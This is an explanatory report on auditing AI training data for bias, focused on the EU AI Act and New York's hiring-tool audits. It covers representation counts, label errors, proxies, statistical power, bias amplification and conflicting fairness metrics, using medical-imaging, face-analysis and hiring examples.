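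Synthetic data, which imitate the patterns in real records, are easier to share if nobody can trace them to a real person. But the provider usually needs a sample of real sensitive data to create them, and the synthetic data may lose the pattern the auditor is looking for. An auditor can also send the tool invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This requires no real person's data, but it tests the tool, not its training data.

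*Fairness versus Privacy* (Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet, 2024) concludes that methods for testing bias while protecting privacy exist but that researchers have not studied them enough. A provider that wants an outside check of ethnic bias can probably arrange one lawfully by running the auditor's test itself, but the Act does not require it to do so.

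## What can an audit of training data show?

An audit of training data can show where the data came from, who it describes and how reliable its labels are. It can find defects that often make a system work worse for some groups, but it cannot show how much worse. In experiments, the same kind of defect has badly affected some systems and made no difference to others.

| Check | Evidence the auditor needs | Defect it can find |
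|---|---|---|
| Origin and consent | Collection records, licences and consent forms | Data the provider had no right to use |
| Composition | Each person's relevant traits, and figures for the people the system will serve | Groups that are missing or too small |
| Labels | The labels, the labellers' instructions and fresh labels for a sample | Wrong, inconsistent or prejudiced labels |
| Missing values | The files before cleaning, and notes on how the provider filled gaps | Gaps concentrated in one group |
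| Proxies | All input variables, and the protected trait for at least a sample of people | Variables that reveal a trait the provider thought it had removed |
| Overlap | Identifiers for the people in the training and test data | Test scores that are too good |

### Where the data came from

For the hiring program described earlier, an auditor would trace a sample of applications back to the employers that supplied them, and ask what right the provider had to reuse each batch. This is mostly paperwork. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to specific checks and classes each as either a control, meaning a review of documents and procedures, or a test. Recording the origin of data, logging consent and keeping a datasheet (a standard description of a data set) are all controls. The check for gaps in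 representation is classed as a test, but the auditor only has to confirm that someone has examined the data for gaps, and could do that without counting the people in the data.

Photograph collections often lack evidence of consent. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 image data sets that researchers had used to test for bias. Most contained pictures copied from the internet. Only four mentioned consent, and creators had withdrawn seven of the data sets. Newer data sets can still contain withdrawn data, so an auditor may have to check where a data set's sources got their own data.

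Xiang and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, built an alternative called FHIBE. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, who agreed to this use, were paid and can withdraw at any time. To produce it, the team collected 28,703 images for about $308,500 and spent roughly $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. FHIBE is a benchmark for testing systems, and its terms forbid training on it except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. Collecting images with consent cost about $10.75 each, which is affordable for a test set, but at that rate ten million training images would cost more than $100 million.

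Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* shows how consent can affect who ends up in the data. Participants had to pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China and four US states could not take part. The team planned an even spread across 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too few older people. It also had to accept people's stated ages and pronouns without checking them. An auditor who read only that the images came from 81 countries and areas would miss these limitations.

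### Counting people

To check a dataset's composition, an auditor counts the people in each group and compares the proportions with those in the population on which the system will be used. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) counted the groups in two sets of photographs that researchers were using as benchmarks for face analysis. They labelled the skin type in one image per person by hand. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were women with darker skin.

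Newer audits have found similar gaps in other data sets. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) found that only about 2% of the faces in AffectNet, a data set of facial expressions, had dark skin. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) found too few darker skin tones in several widely used face data sets, including CelebA and VGGFace2.

Hand-labelling is too slow for millions of images, so auditors use software, which makes mistakes. Suppose 5% of the people in a data set have dark skin. If the software correctly labels 90% of them but also labels 10% of everyone else as dark-skinned, it will report 14%, and the shortage will look much less serious. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) introduces a statistical test that allows for such errors. Cabanas and colleagues compared two ways of calculating skin tone from pixels and concluded that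 the more common one may overlook disparities affecting people with darker skin.

### Checking the labels

An auditor can ask several people to label the same sample and see how often they agree. Matias and colleagues did this with photographs of 1,000 people and a scale of ten skin tones. The labellers chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. These labels are good enough to compare light skin with dark skin, but not to compare neighbouring tones.

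Labels can be wrong even when the people who made them agree. If all the recruiters behind the hiring program preferred men, their decisions would agree closely. A better check is to have qualified people re-rate a random sample blind. If they found 20 clear mistakes in 400 labels, the error rate for the whole data set would probably be between 3% and 7%. The auditor should sample men and women separately, because the overall error rate can be low even when many of the labels for a small group are wrong.

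Medical labels can also be wrong because of software errors. Developers of large chest X-ray data sets often use software to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, note that such software can misread "no change from previous" as "no finding" and so label a patient who is still ill as healthy. They found indirect evidence of this in two data sets. When they used one image per patient and preferred images labelled as showing disease, their models scored considerably better than when they picked the image at random. This suggests that many of the "no finding" labels were wrong, although only rereading the X-rays could confirm it.

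### Missing values, proxies and overlap

Missing values matter most when they are concentrated in one source. *Detection and prioritization of COVID-19 infected patients from CXR images* describes a chest X-ray data set from several hospitals that lacks the sex and age of most patients at one of them. An auditor can't check the balance of men and women at that hospital, and deleting the incomplete records would remove most of its patients. Developers must also decide how to treat uncertain labels. If they label every patient with an uncertain diagnosis as healthy, and doctors are less certain when diagnosing women, the data will understate how many women are ill.

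An auditor can look for proxies by training a simple model to predict the protected trait from the other variables and checking whether it does much better than chance. Some auditors use proxies on purpose. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses occupation, geography and surname as stand-ins for race. A proxy is not always a defect, since speaking a second language may reveal ethnicity but also be useful in a job. The auditor can measure how strongly a variable predicts the trait, but someone else has to decide whether the provider may use that variable.

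Images can contain unintended proxies for traits such as sex. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes a test of whether software could tell a patient's sex from photoacoustic scans, which combine light and ultrasound. The researchers then trained models to detect a disease, using data in which it was equally common in both sexes, more common in men, or found only in men. As the title indicates, learning sex as a shortcut for disease led to biased models. The test pool contained only 40 cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

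Training and test data can easily overlap by accident. In one of the data sets that Weng and colleagues used, a single patient could have as many as 184 X-rays. If a developer divides the images at random, the same patient can appear in both sets, and the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease. Matias and colleagues think this kind of overlap helps explain why some earlier skin-tone classifiers had reported accuracies of 99% on a task where people often disagree. All of a person's images belong in the same set, as do all of a repeat job applicant's records. An auditor can check this quickly if the files include reliable identifiers.

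### Do unbalanced data cause unequal performance?

*Gender Shades* is often the first example people give of biased data, but it did not test what training data do. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with a much better balance of sex and skin type than the older benchmarks. In 2017 they used them to test three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender. These were the error rates:

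| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The pattern was much the same in the South African pictures alone, which were of consistent quality, so poor photographs from some countries did not explain the result. But the companies had not disclosed their training data, so the study could not show that a lack of darker-skinned women in those data caused the errors.

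It did show how an unbalanced benchmark can hide a problem. Microsoft's overall error rate on the new photographs was 6.3%. If its program had made errors at the same rate for each group on a set with Adience's mix of people, the overall rate would have been 2.7%. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts a 2019 follow-up study, which found that the companies had since updated their programs and substantially reduced the gaps.

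The standard reference for a controlled experiment on training data is *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, by Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020). They trained models to detect chest diseases from X-rays, with women supplying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. They kept the number of cases of each disease equal between the sexes and repeated the experiment 20 times. Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even when a quarter of the images came from the minority sex, the models did significantly worse on that sex than models trained on equal numbers. The balanced models were not measurably worse on men than models trained only on men.

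Later work confirmed that the mix of men and women in the training data matters, but found that it explains only part of the performance gap between them. Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment with one image per patient. For collapsed lungs, models did better on men in one data set even when all the training images came from women. In the other data set the gap was reversed, which makes a biological explanation unlikely. Cropping the images to remove the breasts, which can obscure the lungs, did not close the gap. The large gaps for this condition appeared only when the researchers tested on the first data set, whichever one they trained on. Something about those test images or their labels probably caused the gaps, and balancing the training data would not have closed them.

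More recent evidence is also mixed. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model did worse on younger and older patients, who were underrepresented in its training data. Underrepresentation may explain this, but the age groups may also differ in how hard their X-rays are to read. In *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025), a larger balanced training set reduced bias, but one model trained only on white women did best on Black women when outlining a particular brain structure.

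For *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues took partly trained models and trained them further on data in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. In a set of chest X-rays, leaving out older patients made no difference to accuracy on older patients. In a set of skin images, leaving out one source of pictures made the model almost 10% less accurate on that source. A group's share of the earlier training data did not predict which result would occur. A better predictor was how differently the model already represented the two groups internally, which an auditor can't learn from the data alone.

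The study weakens the common assumption that adding more people from a group to the training data will always help that group. It does not show that a developer can safely leave a group out from the start, because these models had seen every group in their earlier training. If an auditor finds that only 5% of job applications came from women, the auditor has a good reason to test the program on women, but not proof that it treats them worse.

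FHIBE can then help explain why a system fails. Xiang and colleagues found that one face detector did worse on people who use "he" pronouns, partly because bald heads were harder to detect. A developer could respond by adding more pictures of bald people to the training data, but wouldn't learn to do so from a count of men and women. They also found that person detectors were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but for lighter skin on FACET, an older benchmark. For one detector, the difference on FHIBE was no longer statistically significant when they compared only pictures showing most of the body. An auditor who used only one of these benchmarks could have reported bias in either direction, depending on which one.

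### When a group is too small to measure

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 cases, of which 200 come from one ethnic group, and the system gets 20 of those 200 wrong. The measured error rate is 10%, but a different 200 people would probably give a different figure. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval, the range of error rates reasonably compatible with the result, is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

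where *p* is the measured error rate and *n* is the number of cases. Here it gives 10% plus or minus 4.2 percentage points, or roughly 6% to 14%. If the system also got 10% of the other 9,800 cases wrong, their interval would be only 9.4% to 10.6%. A test set can therefore be large and still reveal little about a small group.

Comparing groups takes even more data. Suppose the true error rate is 5% for one group and 7% for another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% "power"), and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of cases needed in each group is about

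*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93] / (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200.

If a group makes up 2% of cases, a test set needs 110,000 cases to include 2,200 from that group. With so many cases from the larger group, the auditor would need only about 1,300 from the smaller one, but that would still require a test set of about 65,000. Deliberately collecting extra cases from the small group is usually cheaper. The hiring program's test set, with about 75 women, is far too small for this comparison.

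The relevant sample can be even smaller, because only patients who have a disease count when measuring how often a system misses it. If 20 of the 200 people are ill and the system misses two of them, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%.

Discrimination sometimes affects people with a particular combination of traits, as the results for darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* suggest. Each trait an auditor adds divides the data into smaller groups. Splitting the 200 people by sex and three age bands leaves about 33 in each of the six groups. Three errors in one group would give a measured error rate of 9%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 24%.

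Real medical data can have this problem. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that in one version of MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, only two of 1,295 validation images and 133 of 7,584 test images came from Asian men. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) also used MIMIC-CXR and looked at eight diagnoses. Requiring at least ten positive images for each diagnosis would have completely excluded the Asian, Hispanic and over-80 groups.

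Even FHIBE, which Sony designed for such comparisons, has a median of nine images for each of its 1,234 combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the groups with the best and worst results, they excluded any with fewer than ten people, which was statistically sensible but left the rarest combinations unexamined.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor makes 100 comparisons and no real differences exist, about five will look significant by chance. A standard remedy, which Xiang and colleagues used, is to require stronger evidence for each comparison. With 20 comparisons, the earlier example would need about 4,200 cases per group instead of 2,200. An auditor should therefore decide which groups matter most before looking at the results, and should not treat the absence of a significant difference as proof of equal treatment.

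### Representative of whom?

The AI Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative", but a data set can only be representative of a particular population. If 5% of the past job applications in a training set came from women, that share might match the applicants for jobs as lorry drivers but would be far too low for nurses. The auditor therefore has to know which jobs, country and years the provider intends the system to cover.

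Medical data depend on the setting as well as the place. Patients referred to a skin clinic are much more likely to have cancer than people who photograph a mole at home. *Machine learning for medical imaging* argues that test data must match the patients on whom doctors will use the system. Setting aside a random part of the training data for testing, which is common practice, does not ensure this. A test set drawn from a clinic's patients will closely resemble training data from the same clinic, but it will be a poor guide to how a phone app will perform on photographs taken at home.

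Any numerical test of representativeness compares the data with a reference population. Lafargue and colleagues compare the share of women with 50%, and age and skin type with estimates for the whole world. A representative sample of Finnish patients would probably fail the skin-type test. An auditor can use Finnish figures instead, but should state the choice because it can determine whether the sample passes.

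About 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa and 4% from Europe, so it is a poor sample of the people a European camera system would encounter. Whether that is a problem may depend on what the auditor wants to measure. A test set that matched Europe's population would be best for estimating the overall error rate, but it would contain few people from small minorities, so their error rates would be very uncertain. A test set with extra cases from small groups is better for comparing groups. If the auditor knows each group's true share of the population, they can also weight the results from this set to estimate the overall error rate.

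Balancing several traits at once is difficult. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) that developers often keep the right proportions of each sex and each ethnic group but not of their combinations. A test set could then have the right number of women and the right number of Black people, but hardly any Black women.

### What a careful auditor would write

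"The training data are free from bias" is a conclusion that no audit can support. A careful report would identify the version of the data, the intended use and the population for comparison. It would also give the uncertainty in each result and list the groups that the auditor could not assess. For the hiring program, it might read:

> "We examined the 10,000 applications behind version 3 of the program, which the provider intends for office jobs in the Netherlands. Women submitted 5% of them, far below their share of applicants for such jobs. Two managers re-rated 200 applications from each sex without seeing names or the recruiters' original decisions. Among the applicants the managers considered suitable, the recruiters had rejected more women than men. The test data include 75 women, too few to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 7%. We had no data on ethnicity and draw no conclusion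 about it. We did not test how the finished program ranks applicants."

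## Why can a system be biased after its training data pass an audit?

A system can treat groups unequally even if its training data are lawful, balanced and accurately labelled. Its developer may have chosen the wrong thing to predict, or training may have exaggerated patterns in the data. A hospital or employer may use the system on people unlike those in the data. Because common measures of fairness conflict, a system that passes one fairness test may unavoidably fail another.

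### Predicting the wrong thing

The best-known case is an American program that health systems used to find patients with complex needs, who could then get extra help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the program's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Unlike most outside researchers, they knew what information the program used and what its developer had trained it to predict.

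The program used a year of insurance claims, with race left out, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did this well for both Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

But the hospital wanted to know who was ill, and cost is a distorted measure of illness. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, lack of transport and distrust of the health system. Because less was spent on their care, the program scored Black patients as healthier than they were.

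Patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified for the extra care automatically. At that score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

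A data audit could easily have missed this bias. The claims were genuine and the costs were correct, so checking a sample of labels for errors would have found little. With more Black patients in the data, the program would still have learned the same link between illness and spending. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the program would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable, well-measured quantity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the program complied with privacy law and broke no regulator's rule.

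The AI Act would give an auditor somewhat more to examine, because Article 10 requires providers to address their assumptions about what the data measure. An auditor who questioned the assumption that cost reflects need could have found the fault.

### Training can exaggerate a pattern

Developers often balance a skewed data set, but this does not always work. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied models that recognise objects or activities in photographs. In the imSitu data set, women appeared cooking twice as often as men, but models trained on it predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men. Bias amplification is the term for this effect, in which a model's outputs differ more between groups than its training data did.

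To measure amplification, the researchers trained a second program to predict the gender of the person in a photograph without using the photograph. They first gave it only the correct labels, such as the objects present, with random errors added until the labels were no more accurate than the model's outputs. They then gave it only the model's outputs. If neither input contained information about gender, the program would be right about half the time. Amplification is how much more often the program was right with the model's outputs than with the labels.

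| Training photographs | Men / women | Correct guesses from labels | Correct guesses from model | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (objects), original | 16,225 / 6,601 | 60.53% | 70.46% | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 / 3,078 | 52.85% | 63.22% | 10.37 |
| imSitu (activities), original | 14,199 / 10,102 | 56.46% | 76.93% | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 / 7,342 | 53.20% | 74.83% | 21.63 |

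Balancing the dataset removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but bias amplification was as large as before. Wang and colleagues think this happened because a dataset can't be balanced for features that nobody has labelled. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes, and appear with women more often than with men, a model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking and then label a woman standing next to a child as cooking.

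These figures need careful interpretation because the balanced sets were smaller and the models trained on them were less accurate. The second program also received detailed scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the data, which may account for part of the gap. Moreover, being able to guess someone's group does not prove that a model treats that group badly. In medical imaging, researchers can often recover a patient's group from a model's internal representation of a scan, but *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that this alone does not explain unequal performance.

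Still, later work supports the main result. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) shows mathematically that a simple model can amplify bias even when the two groups are the same size. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes a further problem that arises when group sizes differ, using the example of software that scores English learners' work. Standard training minimises the average error, so a small group has little influence on the result, and the gap between groups can be wider in the software's scores than in the original scores.

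Choices made after training can also affect bias. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that changing an image generator's settings, without retraining it, altered how much it amplified bias. Two companies could therefore use the same data and model but get different amounts of bias, and an audit of the data would not reveal the difference.

Language models can also acquire biases that nobody would find in their data. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that they tend to exaggerate the biases of the people who wrote their training text, and that they prefer text written by language models to text written by humans. A hiring program with that preference might favour applicants who had a chatbot write their cover letter. The paper also finds that many of these biases grow with each generation of models, so a provider can't assume that upgrading will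 help.

### A new hospital, or a new user

An audit compares data with the population the provider intends the system to serve, but the customer may use it on a different population. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained models on an international archive to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, then tested them on images from Italy and Brazil. Both the models' performance and the pattern of bias changed.

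Data can differ greatly between sites. The Brazilian images were smartphone photographs, while the archive's were taken with dermatoscopes, which reveal structures beneath the skin's surface. About 71% of the Brazilian lesions were malignant, compared with 20% in the archive, partly because the researchers kept only Brazilian lesions with a biopsy result. An audit of the archive, however thorough, could not have predicted the results in Brazil.

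AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can be just as sensitive to their surroundings. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an Anthropic model that improved greatly at running a vending machine in the company's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The example concerns performance rather than bias, but it illustrates that a good record at one site can be a poor guide to how a system will behave at another.

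People also decide what to do with a system's output. In the American health program, doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile and could enrol those they thought would benefit, but they corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from each score band would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%.

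Recruiters may not correct for a system's bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes hiring experiments in which people worked with a moderately biased system and copied its racial preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. These results suggest that human oversight, which the AI Act relies on as a safeguard, is weak against moderate bias. The preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendment acknowledges that deployers can cause bias by their own actions. An audit of the provider's data would not cover those actions.

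### Fairness measures that conflict

An auditor who tests the finished system must decide what counts as equal treatment. Suppose a program selects people for interview from two groups of 1,000 applicants each. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are suitable for the job. In both groups, 80% of those it selects are suitable, and it rejects 20% of the suitable applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
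|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Unsuitable but selected | 100 | 40 |
| Share of unsuitable applicants selected | 20% | 5% |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The provider cannot remove this difference while keeping the other two measures equal, because an identity connects them:

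FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that is suitable.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected people who are suitable.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of suitable people the program misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unsuitable people the program selects.

The identity follows from counting correct and wrong selections. The program correctly selects a fraction *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct selection it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong selections by the unsuitable share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. With a PPV of 80%, the program makes one wrong selection for every four correct ones. If the FNR is 20%, the false positive rate is then 0.2 × *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 20% at a base rate of 50% and 5% at a base rate of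 20%.

The conflict disappears only in special cases, such as when the groups have the same base rate or the program makes no mistakes. It was central to a dispute over COMPAS, an American score that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) explains that the news organisation ProPublica accused the score of racial discrimination because its error rates differed by race. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that it was calibrated, meaning that a given prediction was equally reliable for each group, which could be true even though the error rates differed.

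Comparing selection rates, as New York's audits of hiring tools do, would add another conflict, because the program above selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The same choices arise with medical systems. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* notes that forcing equal error rates rules out calibration by group, and may also make a model ignore real differences between forms of a disease.

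The base rate may itself be wrong. If the recruiters' decisions define who was suitable, too few women will count as suitable, and a program that copies the recruiters can do well on both error rates and calibration. Loftus and colleagues warn that neither measure prevents a system from preserving an existing bias. The health program, for example, preserved one even though it was well calibrated for cost.

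The AI Act does not specify which measure to use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that it sets no metric or threshold for accuracy, though providers must justify the metrics they choose. They expect the forthcoming standards to deal mainly with procedure, leaving providers to make value judgements about which errors matter most. An auditor can therefore certify that a system met a particular measure on particular test data, but not that it is fair. Providers have an interest in choosing a measure that their system passes, so it would be better to choose the measure before anyone sees the results.

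### Building on another company's model

Suppose the hiring program's provider starts with a general-purpose language model and adjusts it using the 10,000 old applications. An auditor can read the applications, but usually can't read the far larger collection of text from which the model first learned, because the provider doesn't have access to it either. The model may already have learned associations between names, genders and jobs from that text.

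Article 25(4) of the AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring a written agreement between the two companies. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The rule covers any supplier of an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process, with AI models added by name in the 2026 amendment. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release the model under an open-source licence.

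The article does not mention the supplier's training data. A provider could argue that it needs the data to check for bias, and the supplier could answer that test results and a description of the data are enough. A small provider is unlikely to win that argument with a large AI company.

A separate rule, Article 25(2), applies when a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one and becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Gardhouse and colleagues think AI agents will widen the knowledge gaps between the model's developer, the system's provider and the deployer.

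An audit of only the applications is seriously limited, because the effect of their mix of men and women depends on how the original model represents each group. Alloula and colleagues also proved part of this for the simple case in which a developer retrains only a model's last layer. In that case, if the model represents two groups almost identically, changing their shares in the new data can do little to help or hurt one group more than the other.

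### What auditors need to see

Even when an auditor is allowed to examine everything relevant, the provider usually knows more about what material exists. The provider controls the training data, the test procedures and the records of earlier tests, and it may negotiate which of them the audit covers. It could answer every request honestly and still leave out a test that went badly, because the auditor did not know to ask for it.

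In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) mathematically modeled the incentives of AI vendors and their customers. In the model, a vendor decides how open to be and how much to spend on reducing harm. Its customer decides how closely to monitor the product, and has less reason to monitor it if switching to a competitor is expensive. The vendor's best strategy can be to provide exactly the required documentation and reduce harm less than would be best for society.

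In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 37% when switching is expensive and nobody has independent audit rights, and to 27% when switching is easier. Adding strong audit rights reduces it to zero. These figures rest on illustrative assumptions and do not measure any real market, but the model shows how harm could continue despite thorough paperwork.

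Burnat and Davidson cite Casper and colleagues (2024), who concluded that auditors cannot rigorously test claims about advanced systems from inputs and outputs alone, and also need the model's parameters, training data and evaluation logs. By this standard, Annex VII gives a notified body fairly good access, while voluntary auditors have no right to any of these materials.

### Skewed data and an acceptable system

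A data audit can also flag a system that works well enough. Raumanns and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sies and colleagues of a skin-cancer program already approved for sale. Most of its training images came from men. On a balanced test set, the program showed no statistically significant difference in performance between the sexes, perhaps because the training set was so large. This doesn't prove that it performs equally well for both, but it gives little reason to keep the program from women.

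*FairLLaVA* (2026) tested AI models on chest X-rays. In one data set, White patients were more than twice as common as Black patients, yet the models almost always did best on Black patients. In another, people over 65 were by far the largest age group, but the models never did best on them.

Balanced data can also produce unequal results. Klingenberg and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans from equal numbers of men and women, and it did markedly better on women. In experiments by Raumanns and colleagues, performance gaps between the sexes mostly followed the mix of patients in the training data, but models performed best on younger patients whatever the mix.

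A regulator that rejected systems based on how many people from each group appear in the training data would therefore block some good systems and approve some bad ones. But the AI Act also requires "sufficiently representative" data, so equal results across groups would not automatically excuse a provider with a skewed data set. Because the requirement is only for "sufficiently" representative data, the provider may be able to argue that good results for each group show the data were adequate.

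### What data audits still add

Defenders of data audits can reasonably reply that testing a system reveals a gap without explaining it, and the health program supports their argument. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that without a system's training data and objective, outsiders can only guess why it treats groups differently. The researchers had both for the health program, so they could identify the cause and suggest a remedy.

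The manufacturer repeated the researchers' analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed only what the program predicted, from cost alone to a mixture of cost and health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Someone who knew only that the program favoured white patients might have spent months adding Black patients to the data, with little effect.

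This kind of check need not take much work or data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the predicted quantity is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a statistical tool on the same choice between predicting cost and predicting illness. The tool identified the less biased quantity from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. But the researchers already knew the answer, so the test did not show that the tool can find problems nobody has described before.

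Data audits cannot replace tests of the finished system. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, argues that no theory yet predicts from a data set how biased the resulting model will be, so developers have to measure bias after training. An outcome audit can detect bias amplification, badly chosen settings and associations inherited from another company's model without access to the training data.

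Outcome audits need a trustworthy measure of the truth. An auditor who compared the health program's predictions with patients' actual costs would have passed it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results. Hiring systems are harder to audit because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

Monitoring after sale can catch problems that arise at a new site or from the way people use the system. The AI Act requires providers to include a monitoring plan in their technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, three months before the rules apply to hiring software and the other listed uses. Burnat and Davidson argue that incident reports would also help, because they give regulators evidence that the vendor does not control.

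However, incident reports would probably not have exposed the bias in the health program. The program was already affecting millions of patients when the researchers examined it, and those patients, like rejected job applicants, could not compare their results with anyone else's. To find that kind of bias, someone has to collect and compare each group's results.

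## How have paid outside auditors performed where the law required them?

Paid outside auditors have performed badly in several places where the law required them. In New York, employers must hire auditors to test hiring software for bias, but few employers have published the results. In Europe, a notified body kept approving a breast implant maker that was using unapproved silicone. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors routinely reported that polluting factories were within legal limits. The best evidence for a remedy also comes from Gujarat, where researchers ran an experiment that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

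### New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores or screens people for a job or promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

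Local Law 144 requires an audit of the tool's outcomes. The auditor calculates the percentage of each group that the tool selected, then divides it by the percentage for the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

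The law does not require anyone to examine the training data. Employers usually lease these tools from vendors, and *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data. An auditor of the hiring program described earlier could find that it favours men without learning that the recruiters' labels were the reason. The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would miss discrimination by age or disability.

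If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large gap among the top candidates. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 and 70 of them are men, it interviews 14% of the men but only 6% of the women, so the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

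### Why so few audits appeared

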